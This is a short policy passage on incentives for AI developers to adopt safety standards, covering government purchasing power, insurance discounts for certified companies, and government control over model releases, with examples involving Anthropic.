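Government purchasing rules will raise standards only if the government wants higher ones, and a powerful customer can also press a developer to lower them. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company lost the contract as a result, according to the Future of Life Institute.

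An insurer such as AIUC could offer certified companies lower premiums, but the discount would persuade a company to get certified only if it saved more than the certificate cost. A company that pays $1 million a year for insurance would need a discount of more than 20 per cent to justify a $200,000 certification. Refusing to insure uncertified companies would put more pressure on them, though the largest developers could choose to bear many of their own losses.

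Control over releases is a much stronger incentive than any of these. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it. The department cited national security and did not need a published safety standard.
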